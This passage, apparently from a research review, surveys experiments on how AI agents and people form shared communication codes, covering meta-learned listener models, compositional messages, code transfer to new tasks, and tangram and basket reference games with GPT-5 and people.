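*Few-shot Language Coordination by Modeling Theory of Mind* turned this into a referential game with photographs and captions in ten languages. Each listener knew 5,000 words, divided unevenly and at random among the languages. A speaker and a listener played 20 games in a row. In each game, the listener had to pick the right photograph out of ten similar ones.

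The speaker generated five captions in each language. A second network, the model of the listener, then predicted which photograph the listener would choose after each of the 50 captions. The speaker sent the caption *m* that maximised

P(right choice | *m*, the listener's choices so far) × exp(−*κ* × cost of *m*).

The second factor penalises long messages, but *κ* was zero in this game, so only the prediction counted. After each game, the model adjusted its parameters to fit the listener's actual choices.

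Twenty games are normally far too few to train a neural network, so the researchers used meta-learning, training a network to learn new cases quickly. For each listener in training, they made five small adjustments to the model based on some of the listener's choices, then tested how well it predicted the listener's other choices. They changed the model's starting parameters until these adjustments worked well for many listeners. They trained on 80 listeners and tested the speaker with 20 new ones.

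| How the speaker chose its caption | Success |
|---|---|
| The caption its own network found most likely | 37.4% |
| Using a fixed model of a listener | 42.8% |
| Using a model that adapted to the listener | 58.2% |
| By consulting the actual listener's network | 91.2% |

The adaptive model closed just under two fifths of the gap between the first speaker and the last. Its predictions also became more accurate over the 20 games, which is more direct evidence that it was learning about the individual listener. The large remaining gap shows that the 50 captions nearly always included suitable ones, but the speaker often couldn't identify them.

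In a second test, speakers guided listeners through household tasks with instructions that covered anything from a whole task to a single action. Adaptive speakers helped listeners complete more tasks with less instruction than speakers who chose the level of detail at random, unless the penalty for long instructions was very high. In that case, the adaptive speakers mostly gave brief, general instructions and did no better.

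These speakers can judge what a partner understands, and they carry this skill from one listener to the next. But they can't acquire a new code this way. If a listener knew only Finnish, which wasn't among the ten languages, the speakers couldn't produce a Finnish caption however much they adapted.

### Practising with a growing population

An agent can learn to cope with new partners only if its training partners differ enough from one another. In *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021) argue that a fixed population doesn't stay diverse enough, because its members adapt to one another and end up with the same habits. Their method therefore lets the population grow during training.

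Their agents described photographs in English or English sentences in German. All of them started by learning from 5,000 human examples. For listeners, training then repeated the following steps:

1. A "meta-listener" practises with every speaker in the population, using the same kind of meta-learning as the model of the listener above.
2. The newest speaker practises with the improved meta-listener, which changes how it speaks.
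3. This speaker goes back to the human examples, so that it doesn't drift away from ordinary language.
4. It joins the population, next to its earlier versions.

A "meta-speaker" trains in the same way with a growing population of listeners. The population keeps up to 200 past agents of each kind.

Gupta and colleagues repeated the procedure five times and paired agents from different runs. These pairs were almost as accurate as pairs from the same run. When they did the same with an earlier method that used a fixed population, success depended heavily on the partner. Both methods used the human examples, so access to English can't explain the difference.

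The agents' English also improved. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the wording matches human captions, the meta-speaker got 29.3, compared with 25.4 for the method with a fixed population and 24.2 for agents that had learned only from the human examples. But a simpler method, which periodically reset some agents to their state just after learning from the human examples, got 28.4, so regular contact with human language may account for much of the improvement.

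In photograph games with 45 students, the new agents did better than agents from the other methods, both as speakers and as listeners. The researchers had excluded human captions that gave inconsistent results with other people or differed too much from the reference captions, so the listening agents received clearer English than they would in ordinary conversation.

Agents trained without human examples learned to understand only each other. In a version of the game with 2,000 human examples, agents that ignored the examples and trained purely by self-play had the highest accuracy of all with their own partners, but their BLEU score was about zero.

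### Messages in a space of meanings

Agents that learn from rewards generally tend to move away from human language, a problem that Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) call language drift in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. To counter it, they had an ordinary language model propose several messages and had the agent learn which of them worked best in the game. With human partners, this worked better than the other methods they tried.

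Agents can also use human language without speaking in sentences. A neural network usually represents ten symbols as ten lists of numbers, each with a single 1 in a different place and zeros everywhere else. Every symbol is then equally far from every other, so an unfamiliar symbol gives the listener no clue to its meaning. Word embeddings instead represent words as points in a space, and training on large amounts of text places words with similar meanings close together. A listener that knows the point for "dog" can therefore make a good guess about "puppy".

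Tucker, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Discrete Communication in Semantic Spaces*, had agents choose their messages from a fixed set of such points. In the game, the listener had to choose between two pictures of different kinds of thing, such as a horse and a truck, so guessing would be right half the time. The agents learned mainly from rewards, but also had 100 labelled examples that each linked a picture to the point for its name. The researchers left one kind of animal and one kind of vehicle out of the training.

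| Message | Familiar kinds: points | Familiar kinds: ordinary symbols | Omitted kinds: points | Omitted kinds: ordinary symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the trained speaker | 93% | 96% | 66% | 69% |
| The name of the kind | 93% | 96% | 58% | 50% |
| A person's own description | 70% | not possible | 56% | not possible |

Agents that had trained together did slightly better with ordinary symbols than with points, but points helped when the message came from outside. When people wrote descriptions the listener had never seen and a language model turned each one into a point, the listener chose the right picture 70% of the time. The improvement for omitted kinds was small, at 56% to 58%.

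One hundred examples are very few, but they only had to link the pictures to a map of meanings the language model had already learned from human text. The map also removes the permutation symmetry, because swapping "dog" and "truck" would place the truck among the animals, and the listener would then misread "puppy". Two agents with the same map and similar examples therefore have a reason to use the same code.

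Tucker and colleagues also tested whether people could read a code in which agents had placed the points themselves, without human examples. They showed people a chart with eight labelled points and one unlabelled point, and asked which of two pictures the unlabelled point stood for. People were right 70% of the time. One picture always showed an animal and the other a vehicle, so people only had to see which group the point was closer to. The scoring had encouraged these groups to form by penalizing agents more for confusing an animal with a vehicle than for confusing two animals. A follow-up paper, *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022), found that people also learned codes of this kind faster and better than codes made of ordinary symbols.

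### Giving separate teams the same language

If every team learns the same human language, agents from different teams should be able to work together without studying one another. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, used large language models as teachers. They had language-model agents play a team game, such as a simulated search-and-rescue mission, and recorded what each agent wrote in each situation. They then trained much smaller networks on the same game, with the total penalty

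*L* = *L*(game) + *λ* Σ [1 − cos(*c*, *e*)].

Here *c* is the network's message, a list of 256 numbers, and *e* is the embedding of the sentence that a language model wrote in the same situation. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, so the second term pulls messages towards human language, with a strength set by *λ*. To communicate with a stranger, the network replaces its message with the recorded sentence closest to it.

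Li and colleagues report that the networks could work with language-model agents they had not trained with. These agents were like the ones that had supplied the example sentences, so the test did not cover teammates who use language differently. *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also uses data from a language model to give messages human meanings, but compresses the messages into discrete symbols.

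In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested agents with partners from separate training runs. In their game, four agents search a large grid for two prey, and each agent sees only the squares around it. The researchers invented a language of six words: "prey", "north", "south", "east", "west" and "center". A program they wrote used this language to describe what each agent saw, and the agents learned to produce and understand these descriptions while they learned to hunt.

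The researchers then assembled teams of hunters from up to four separate runs. Hunters that had learned the six words did only moderately worse in mixed teams, and had the highest success rate in every combination. Hunters that had invented their own codes did clearly worse as the teams became more mixed. Hunters that exchanged no messages also did slightly worse in mixed teams, probably because separate teams had developed different habits of movement, and a common language can't prevent that part of the loss.

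Toquebiau and colleagues also trained hunters with their own version of the method of Li and colleagues. In mixed teams, these hunters' performance fell about as much as that of hunters with invented codes. Their version's messages had only four numbers and went straight to the other hunters without first becoming sentences, so this isn't a direct test of the original. Still, the result suggests that making messages more like human language may not be enough for hunters to work with new partners. Two messages can both be fairly close to "prey north" and still differ in ways that confuse a new partner. Hunters that use the actual words avoid this problem because they send exactly the same message.

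The hunters also responded to messages from people. When the researchers inserted "north" by hand, the hunters went north more often than they did without a message. The effect of "west" was less clear, because these hunters already tended to go west.

However, strangers can say only what the common language has words for. A hunter can tell any other hunter where it sees prey, but the language has no words for "you go left and I'll go right".

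## Whether a code carries over to new inputs and new tasks

Speakers with six words can describe more than six situations by combining the words. This matters even to partners who already understand each other, because they may have to describe things they did not encounter in training or use their code for a different task.

### Combining symbols

A code is compositional if the meaning of each message follows from the meanings of its parts and their arrangement. Suppose a sender and a receiver train with red circles, red triangles and blue triangles, and later meet a blue circle. Both of these codes work perfectly in training:

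| Object | Compositional code | Arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | AK | AK |
| Red triangle | AL | CM |
| Blue triangle | BL | BK |
| Blue circle (new) | BK | ? |

In the compositional code, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape. The agents have already used B for blue and K for circle, so they can send BK for a blue circle. The arbitrary code gives them no way to work out the message for a blue circle. The compositional code also takes less learning, because 100 colours and 100 shapes require 200 symbol meanings instead of 10,000 separate messages.

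One would therefore expect the pairs that cope best with new combinations to have the most compositional codes. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* found almost no sign of this. Its pairs described objects with two to four features, and the researchers kept 10% of the combinations out of training. They measured compositionality in three ways. One measure, positional disentanglement, averages this quantity over the positions in a message:

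[I(*s*; *a*₁) − I(*s*; *a*₂)] / H(*s*).

Here *s* is the symbol in that position, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the features it carries the most and second most information about. I is mutual information and H is entropy. A position scores 1 if its symbol depends on the colour alone, and 0 if it carries as much information about the shape as about the colour.

The researchers compared compositionality with accuracy on the held-out combinations in 141 versions of the game and found a statistically significant correlation in only four. The test could easily have missed moderate correlations, because most versions had ten training runs or fewer, and with ten runs a correlation had to be nearly 0.8 to count as significant. But the individual codes also suggest that the relationship is weak. In one version with many successful runs, codes with more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional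 scores from 0.02 to 0.72.

The researchers tested how one such code works. The objects had two features with 100 possible values each, and the messages had three symbols. The pair handled more than 99% of new combinations correctly. The researchers then scrambled some of the symbols before the receiver got them.

| Symbols left intact | First feature right | Second feature right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 1% | 3% |
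| 2 only | 1% | 68% |
| 3 only | 89% | 1% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3% |
| 2 and 3 | 89% | 69% |

Symbol 3 mostly gives the first feature and symbol 2 mostly gives the second. Symbol 1 conveys almost no information alone, but it resolves whatever the other two leave ambiguous, much as "river" clarifies which kind of bank someone means. Two symbols would have been enough for a fully compositional code, but the agents learned a messier one that also worked for new objects.

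Compositionality may still be useful. Among codes with a positional score above 0.5, 90% were more than 80% accurate on new combinations. Newly trained receivers also learned compositional codes more easily. The correlation between compositionality and learning speed was 0.87 for receivers with the original design and 0.35 for receivers with a very different one. Kharitonov and Baroni reached a different conclusion about learning speed in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (2020), using codes designed by hand. Codes that emerge in training can differ in many ways at once, so the correlation doesn't establish that compositionality makes them easy to learn.

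### When the receiver learns the training objects too well

A pair can fail with a new object for two different reasons. The sender may use the same message for two objects, or it may send a perfectly distinctive message that the receiver misreads. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that the usual training penalty for a reconstruction game is exactly the sum of these two problems:

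*L* = H(*X* | *M*) + 𝔼 D(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The first term is the uncertainty that even an ideal receiver would have about the object *X* after receiving the message *M*. The second measures how far the real receiver's interpretation, ρ, is from the ideal one, ρ*. If BK stands equally often for a blue circle and a green square, the first term is 1 bit for that message. If BK always means a blue circle but the receiver gives that meaning a probability of 1/4, the first term is 0 and the second is 2 bits.

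Rita and colleagues then trained pairs on 4,000 objects from a set of a million, each with six features that could take ten values. The first term soon fell to almost zero, even for objects the pair had never seen, so the sender's messages were distinctive enough to tell objects apart. The second term kept falling for the training objects but rose for new ones. The receiver was overfitting, or learning peculiarities of the training objects that didn't apply to others.

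By memorising thousands of odd messages, the receiver also made the sender's code worse, because the sender was then rewarded for sending odd messages. To prevent this, the researchers replaced the receiver after every change to the sender, training each new one from scratch until it stopped improving on a separate set of objects.

| How the receiver trained | Features right on new objects | Topographic similarity |
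|---|---|---|
| Continuously, as usual | 58% | 0.22 |
| Continuously, with the best of the cheaper remedies | 87% | 0.30 |
| Replaced each time and stopped early | 95% | 0.39 |

Topographic similarity, another measure of compositionality, is the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ. The researchers measured accuracy with new receivers trained on each finished code, so the gap between 58% and 95% comes from differences between the codes. A receiver with little training can understand only a fairly regular code, so the sender has to produce one.

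When Rita and colleagues varied how long each new receiver trained, compositionality and accuracy on new objects rose and fell together. They suggest that earlier studies missed this link because ordinary training always overfits, which leaves both scores in a narrow range. The amount of training could affect both scores, so the link doesn't prove that one causes the other. The link disappeared in games with photographs, although accuracy still improved. It rose from 39% to 69% when agents trained on 1% of a set of face photographs.

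The pairs in the 2020 experiments had also seen far more of the possible combinations than these pairs had (90% versus 0.4%). An irregular code may be good enough when only a few combinations are new, but not when almost all of them are.

### Learning parts before wholes

In the methods so far, agents have to discover the parts of an object while learning to describe the whole. *CTD* (Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov, 2026) splits this into two steps.

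In the first step, the sender sees several targets that share only one property, such as a blue circle and a blue square. It averages its internal representations of them, which leaves "blue" as the obvious message. It then picks the entry closest to that average from a codebook, a list of learned vectors that serve as words. In the second step, the sender describes whole objects by combining words from this codebook. The test uses only combinations that the sender didn't see while training in the second step.

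| Objects | Second step only | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial objects with five features | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Pictures of coloured shapes | 26% | 81% | 99% |
| Pairs of handwritten digits | 41% | 89% | 81% |
| QR codes | 98% | 48% | 95% |

In the first three rows, agents that had learned only single concepts could already describe whole objects far better than agents that had trained on whole objects from the start. Extra training therefore can't be the main reason the two-step method works. Carmeli and colleagues call these first-step results "zero-shot", meaning that the combinations were new. The partners had trained together.

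When the researchers showed one target at a time instead of two, the codes for the artificial objects became almost as unsystematic as random ones. A sender shown only one blue circle can't know whether "blue" or "circle" matters.

The QR codes contain the same kind of information as the artificial objects, but their features aren't visible as separate parts, and learning parts first didn't help. Agents that skipped that step reached 98% on new combinations with a code that hardly matched the features, which is another case of generalising without compositionality. Results were also less clear for everyday photographs than for the simple images.

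The method needs a lot of help from people, who have to know which concepts matter and group the training images accordingly. The researchers also set the number of words to the number of concepts, and the length of each message to the number of concepts it had to express. The agents worked out which word stood for which concept, but they didn't have to discover the concepts.

### Using an old code for a new task

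A code that works for new objects may still lack information that a different task requires. *Emergent Communication at Scale* (Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ease-and-transfer test to check this. Experimenters freeze a trained speaker and train new listeners to use its messages for other tasks, such as classifying an image, naming its attributes or reconstructing it. They measure how quickly the new listeners learn (ease) and how well they do in the end (transfer). This isn't zero-shot transfer, because every new listener trains with the right answers.

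Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, used the test to compare speakers trained on clear and noisy channels. Each speaker had learned to describe a photograph with ten symbols so that a listener could find it among 1,024 candidates. On the noisy channel, each symbol had a 50% chance of arriving blank. Speakers on that channel couldn't see which symbols were lost, and learned to spread the information over the message.

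The new listeners trained for 10,000 steps, or 30,000 when the task was to name the kind of object. The researchers measured the listeners' final performance but not their learning speed. For the first and third tasks in the table, the listener had 4,096 candidates, and the researchers added random noise to the images.

| New listener's task | Clear channel: ordinary speaker | Clear channel: noise-trained speaker | Half the symbols blank: ordinary speaker | Half the symbols blank: noise-trained speaker |
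|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the photograph | 88% | 85% | 36% | 41% |
| Name the kind of object | 14% | 14% | 7% | 8% |
| Find the face | 62% | 60% | 26% | 31% |
| Judge facial attributes | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Training the original pairs with noise helped the new listeners only slightly, and only when the new listeners' own channel was noisy. It helped the original pairs much more. With half the symbols blank and 4,096 candidates, the noise-trained pairs found the right photograph 68% of the time, and the ordinary pairs 6%. The benefit may have been smaller for the new listeners partly because they could learn to work around blanks, whereas the listeners in the ordinary pairs had never encountered one. So the ordinary speakers' messages were probably less fragile than the 6% suggests.

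Vital and colleagues conclude from the 14% accuracy that the messages contain no particular information about the kind of object. That seems too strong, since guessing among 1,000 kinds would be right about 0.1% of the time. The 85% for facial attributes is less impressive than it looks, because a listener that ignored the messages and always gave the more common answer would also do well, and the score didn't drop even when half of each message was missing.

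The speaker's original task mattered more than the noise. When ordinary speakers had trained with 16 candidates instead of 1,024, new listeners found the right photograph only 37% of the time and named the kind of object only 7% of the time. More candidates force a speaker to include more detail, some of which is useful elsewhere. Even so, the speakers left out details they didn't need. New listeners who reconstructed faces got hats, sunglasses and hair colour right, but not skin tone or the direction the person was facing.

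Vital and colleagues also found that the original listener's training affected the code. New listeners found the photograph 88% of the time if the original listener had learned from rewards alone, but only 58% of the time if it had received the right answer after every game.

### When familiar tasks become harder

Sometimes the task stays the same but the old messages are no longer detailed enough, as when Samiei and colleagues moved their pairs of agents from pictures of one digit or shape to pictures of two. With photographs, they instead switched to candidates that looked alike. Accuracy fell from about 90% to below 50% for the best ordinary method, and fell further for two others.

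Their remedy lets the sender improve its message before sending it:

1. In early training, the sender plays both roles, so it develops a listening module of its own.
2. It then trains with a real receiver, and the two learn to interpret messages in similar ways.
3. In a harder test, the sender drafts messages for the candidates and uses its listening module to check whether it could tell them apart.
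4. It adjusts the part of its network that writes messages, repeats the check up to 300 times, and sends the final version.

The receiver never changes, and the two agents exchange no extra messages. The sender can write up to 15 symbols, although it used at most four in training.

| Images | Ordinary test | Harder test, no adaptation | Sender adapts to the candidates | Sender adapts to the test images in general |
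|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90% | 48% | 59% | 57% |
| Shapes | 89% | 48% | 56% | 51% |
| ImageNet photographs | 90% | 44% | 71% | 69% |
| COCO photographs | 89% | 50% | 67% | 58% |

A sender that adapts to the candidates in each game has an advantage, because it can see what the receiver might confuse with the target. The last column is a fairer comparison, because there the sender practised on unlabelled test images without adapting to each game's candidates. It still did better than without adaptation. But none of the adapted senders came close to their accuracy in the ordinary test.

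The sender's own understanding is also an imperfect guide to the receiver's. If the sender adapts for too long, accuracy falls again, because the messages become clearer to the sender but not to the receiver. Letting the sender adjust its listening module as well made the results unstable or much worse, because it could then make a message clearer to itself by changing how it reads the message instead of writing a better one.

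Adaptation also takes time. For digits, a message took 44 milliseconds with adaptation and 0.15 milliseconds without it. Samiei and colleagues consider this delay impractical for systems that must respond immediately.

### Moving signalling robots to another simulator

The setting can change even if the task and the partner don't. In *Behavioral Persistence and Incomplete Functional Transfer of Co-evolved Communication in Evolutionary Robotics*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) took two simulated robots that had evolved together in a two-dimensional world. They had to find food while avoiding obstacles, and could signal to each other. Montes-Gonzalez then ran the same controllers, still in simulation, in a three-dimensional world with friction, inertia and realistic collisions.

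The controllers' parameters stayed the same, but Montes-Gonzalez had to correct how the program turned the controllers' decisions into movement. For example, a robot that tried to turn away from a wall kept rolling forward and slid along it. After these corrections, one robot reached the food in one of 30 runs and the other never did.

Montes-Gonzalez suspected that the signals had relied on the layout of the old world, where the partner might have been able to tell roughly where to go from a signal. In a second experiment, whenever one robot signalled and the other was still far from the food, the program gave the other robot the direction of its partner instead of the direction of the food. With this change, the less successful robot got closer to the food in seven of the 30 runs and less close in four, but it still never reached the food.

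Montes-Gonzalez concludes that some of the signalling carried over to the new world but no longer produced successful cooperation. The evidence is weak. The second experiment shows that a robot sometimes signalled and that its partner responded to a changed direction reading, but it doesn't show that the partner understood the signal. Both robots could also sense the direction of the food and how near it was, so they might have failed simply because they couldn't steer around the new world's obstacles.

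Switching off the signals in both simulators would help distinguish a failure of the code from poor navigation. The study doesn't include this test or a score for the same robots in their original world, and it covers only one pair of controllers. Montes-Gonzalez suggests retraining the receiving robot while leaving the sender unchanged, which would at least show whether the old signals are still useful to a robot that can navigate.

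### Storing a code for each situation

Instead of making one code work everywhere, a system could keep many codes and choose between them. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SANEmerg*, propose this for future mobile networks, in which separate agents would manage applications, routing and radio signals. When a user makes a request, the system would proceed as follows:

1. An agent works out what the user needs and divides the task among suitable agents.
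2. A central controller searches a library of earlier codes, indexed by the type of task, the environment and the team of agents.
3. If it finds a match for all three, the agents use the stored code.
4. If not, they develop a new code from scratch by trial and error, and then begin the task.

The last step resembles an establishment phase, but it is full training and could take far longer than a short lesson at the start of an episode. The library could also become very large. With ten types of task, ten environments and every possible pair from 20 agents, it would need 10 × 10 × 190 = 19,000 codes. Larger teams would add many more.

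Xiao and colleagues tested a single pair of agents on a prototype 5G network, but not the library. One agent observed what kind of application a phone was running, such as a video call or an online game, and sent messages to the other, which allocated radio capacity. The researchers trained the pair to put the most useful parts of a message first, so that it could drop the rest when the connection was slow, and penalised needlessly complex messages. The pair reached about 96% accuracy at 250 bits per second. An earlier method peaked at about 76% and needed three times as much capacity.

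These results show that one pair can keep using its code when bandwidth changes, without further training. They don't show how often a stored code would fit a later request, or how long the agents would need to create a new one. A partial match would be a particular problem, because if one member of a team changed, the design would have the agents start from scratch, even if the newcomer could have learned the old code much faster.

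## Conventions between people and language models

People who speak the same language still have no ready name for an oddly shaped figure or an unfamiliar gadget, so they must agree on one if they have to refer to it repeatedly. Psychologists have studied this process for decades. Researchers now run the same experiments with language models, which learned from human text and so start with much the same vocabulary as a human partner.

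### The tangram game

A tangram is a figure built from simple geometric shapes that may look a little like a person or an animal but has no established name. In *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986), a director had to get a matcher to put 12 tangrams in a particular order. The two could talk freely but couldn't see each other's arrangement. They did this six times with the same figures in different orders. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) quote one director's first description of a figure, which started with someone trying to climb stairs and went on to the position of the feet.

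When people repeatedly describe the same object to a partner, their descriptions soon get shorter. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" becomes "martini". This typically takes three to six repetitions, and people who missed the early rounds often can't understand the short label. The partners use the long descriptions to establish a code within the episode, and that code consists of short labels made of English words.

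Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe this as joint work. The director offers a description, and the partners repair, extend or replace it until both accept it, while trying to keep their combined effort low. Psychologists call the result a conceptual pact, a temporary and flexible agreement to see an object in a particular way. For example, one pair might agree to call an object "the shiny cylinder", while another pair would call it "the silver pipe" (Metzing and Brennan, *When conceptual pacts are broken*, 2003).

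People can keep to a pact about what to call something after the situation that made it useful has changed. In an experiment that Hawkins and colleagues describe, people called a shoe "the shoe" when it was the only one, and switched to something like "the pennyloafer" when the other objects were also shoes. When the original objects came back, many kept saying "pennyloafer", although "shoe" would have been enough.

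### Why descriptions get shorter

Practice alone doesn't explain the shortening. People who described the same figures repeatedly for an imaginary future partner didn't shorten their descriptions, and sometimes lengthened them. Speakers also kept their descriptions long when they learned that the listener was making mistakes. Hawkins and colleagues therefore built a model in which the speaker learns what words mean to a particular listener. The speaker prefers the description *u* with the highest value of

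(1 − *w*) log P(target | *u*) − *w* × length of *u*,

averaged over the meanings the listener might attach to the words. P is the probability that the listener connects the description with the target, and *w* sets how much brevity matters.

Suppose there are two figures, and the speaker knows two words that might suit the target. At first, the speaker is 55% confident that the listener will connect each word with the target rather than the other figure. If the speaker uses both words and they point to different figures, the listener ignores them and guesses. The last two rows of the table show the results after confidence has risen to 95%.

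| Confidence in each word | Words used | Listener led to the target | Listener left unsure | Listener misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | One | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| 55% | Two | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| 95% | One | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 95% | Two | 90% | 9.5% | 0.25% |

The second word helps because the logarithm penalises misleading the listener much more heavily than leaving the listener unsure. It doesn't make a correct choice more likely, since an unsure listener guesses right half the time. At 95% confidence, the second word's benefit is only about a fifth of what it was at 55%, but the penalty for using it stays the same, so the speaker drops it after a few successes.

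### When the partner changes

In Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiment, someone new to the task replaced the listener after six rounds. The speakers went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again with the new partner. Misunderstandings were rare throughout, at about 2.3%. The speakers evidently kept track of who knew the labels, whereas agents with a fixed code use it with everyone.

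If people always started again with each new partner, though, no community would ever have common names for things. The model of Hawkins and colleagues solves this with two levels of belief. If *Dₖ* is the history with partner *k*, φₖ is what words mean to that partner and Θ is what they generally mean in the community, then

P(φₖ, Θ | *Dₖ*) ∝ P(*Dₖ* | φₖ) P(φₖ | Θ) P(Θ).

A speaker who has heard only one partner say "martini" can't tell whether the label is that partner's habit or common usage. When a second and third partner use it too, common usage becomes the better explanation, and the speaker can try the label with a stranger. This reasoning leads to different predictions from those of two simpler models.

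| What the speaker keeps track of | First description for a second partner | First description for later partners |
|---|---|---|
| One set of meanings for everyone | Stays short | Stays short |
| Separate meanings for each partner | Back to full length | Back to full length |
| Both levels | Longer again | Shorter with each new partner |

An experiment tested the predictions with 92 people in groups of four. Each person played with the other three one at a time, for 16 turns each, using the same four tangrams. Descriptions became shorter with each partner and longer again after each change of partner, but the first description for each new partner was shorter than for the one before. People who weren't currently playing each other also came to use more of the same words. Only the two-level model predicted all of these results.

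Some of the improvement with new partners could come from general practice at describing tangrams, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. But separate groups ended up with different labels, which practice alone would not produce. A pact can therefore become a convention, though labels were unusually likely to spread in these groups because they were small and closed.

### GPT-5 with people and with copies of itself

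In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of people, pairs of copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, and mixed pairs on a version of the game. Each pair had ten tangrams, and the partners took turns as director. After every turn, both partners saw which figure the director had meant and which one the matcher had chosen. Each figure came up once in each of the game's five blocks. The researchers did not tell the human players whether their partner was a person.

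| | Human pairs | AI pairs | Mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first block | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Accuracy, last block | 93% | 99% | about 70% |
| Words per description, first block | 20 | 58 | in between |
| Words per description, last block | 6 | 56 | about 30 |

The AI pairs started badly but overtook the human pairs, though they hardly shortened their descriptions. They also repeated themselves much more. Jones and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words shared by two successive descriptions of a figure, divided by the number of different words across both. Overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs and to only 0.30 in mixed pairs, while AI pairs ended at about twice the human level.

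Producing another forty words takes a person time and effort, but GPT-5 had no obvious incentive to be brief. It also had access to every earlier description in the transcript.

The mixed pairs' low accuracy needs another explanation, because people and AIs both did well with their own kind. The contrast resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play in separately trained agents, even though everyone here used English. One difference was in how people and AIs described the figures. A language model classed 68% of the human pairs' descriptions as analogies, such as "the ice skater", compared with 5% of the AI pairs' descriptions. The AI pairs mostly described the geometric shapes, or mixed shapes with analogies. People in mixed pairs often proposed a short label that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

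When GPT-5 directed and a person matched, the success of a description also made no significant difference to how closely the next one resembled it. In every other combination of director and matcher, descriptions changed less after a success.

### Why a humanlike style was not enough

In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. A description might start as "leaping dancer" with details of the figure's head, arm and leg, and end as just "leaping dancer". With these instructions, the mixed pairs' messages were as short as those of human pairs and combined analogies and geometry in a similar way. GPT-5 also became more likely to stay with a description that had worked.

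Accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary prompt, but both accuracy and word overlap remained well below those of human pairs. However, 59% of the participants with this version thought their partner was human, up from 12% with the ordinary prompt.

A prompt can change how long a description is, but the partners still have to see the same likeness in a figure. "Leaping dancer" works badly if the listener sees someone falling over. Copies of GPT-5 have the same training and process images in the same way, so they will probably see the same likeness. Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need similar biases in interpretation before they can form a convention. This fits the results, but the experiment didn't measure how people and GPT-5 interpreted each figure.

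A simpler difficulty, variation in wording, may have contributed. AI pairs repeat their wording so closely that a matcher can find the old description in the transcript and see which figure it referred to. People change their wording more, even with one another, so a matcher has to recognise the same idea in different words. Testing GPT-5 with human directors who always repeat their labels exactly would show how much this variation matters.

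With the new prompt, AI pairs were brief, consistent and accurate. However, the researchers had developed the prompt by watching games between AI pairs and adjusting it until the descriptions looked human, which gave these pairs an advantage over the mixed pairs.

### Do newer models shorten their descriptions unprompted?

An earlier experiment found no sign of conventions even in AI pairs. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of 12 baskets instead of tangrams and kept the same partner as director for all four rounds. Accuracy fell from 92% to 77% in pairs of GPT-5.2, a later model, while human pairs improved from 80% to over 90%. When GPT-5.2 directed and a person matched, accuracy started at 85% and fell sharply, partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order. When a person directed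 and GPT-5.2 matched, first-round accuracy was the lowest of any pairing and didn't improve.

GPT-5.2 played the main experiment with reasoning switched off to keep replies fast. In single sessions with reasoning on, pairs finished at 92% to 100%, so the decline may come more from lapses of attention to the task than from an inability to agree on names. The researchers also paired GPT-5.2 with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. These pairs generally did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, which fits the idea that similar models communicate more easily with each other, but the researchers ran each combination at most twice.

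Members of both teams then worked together to find out why their results differed. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or copies of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's latest model at the time. Half the games used a general instruction to be informative but concise, and the other half used an instruction to keep track of earlier descriptions and systematically shorten them.

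With the general instruction, both models were accurate but wordy. GPT-5.2 pairs used about 1,250 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs about 710, and these totals fell only modestly over five rounds. The explicit instruction cut them by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5's descriptions of all 12 baskets shrank from 59 words in the first round to 33 in the last, fewer than three words per basket. In the last round, it used only words it had used in the previous round, and accuracy was 97.5%.

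The newer models could shorten their descriptions when told to, but did not work out for themselves that they should. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including answer format and interaction rules, so the instruction to be brief may not explain the whole difference. The games had no human players, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 would do better than GPT-5 when paired with a person.

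Accuracy was high in every condition this time. One likely reason is that the models now received the pictures from earlier rounds as well as the transcript. In the first basket experiment they saw only the current picture, which made it harder to connect an old description with the basket it described.

A shortened label also has to keep the words that distinguish one object from another. In some less accurate games, AI pairs settled on labels such as "dark round basket", which could fit several baskets. People seem to choose more carefully which words to keep. Hawkins and colleagues note that in tangram games, people are more likely to keep a word that applies to one figure, such as "skater", than words they use for several, such as "guy" or "leg".

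### Do AI pairs agree on names or just describe alike?

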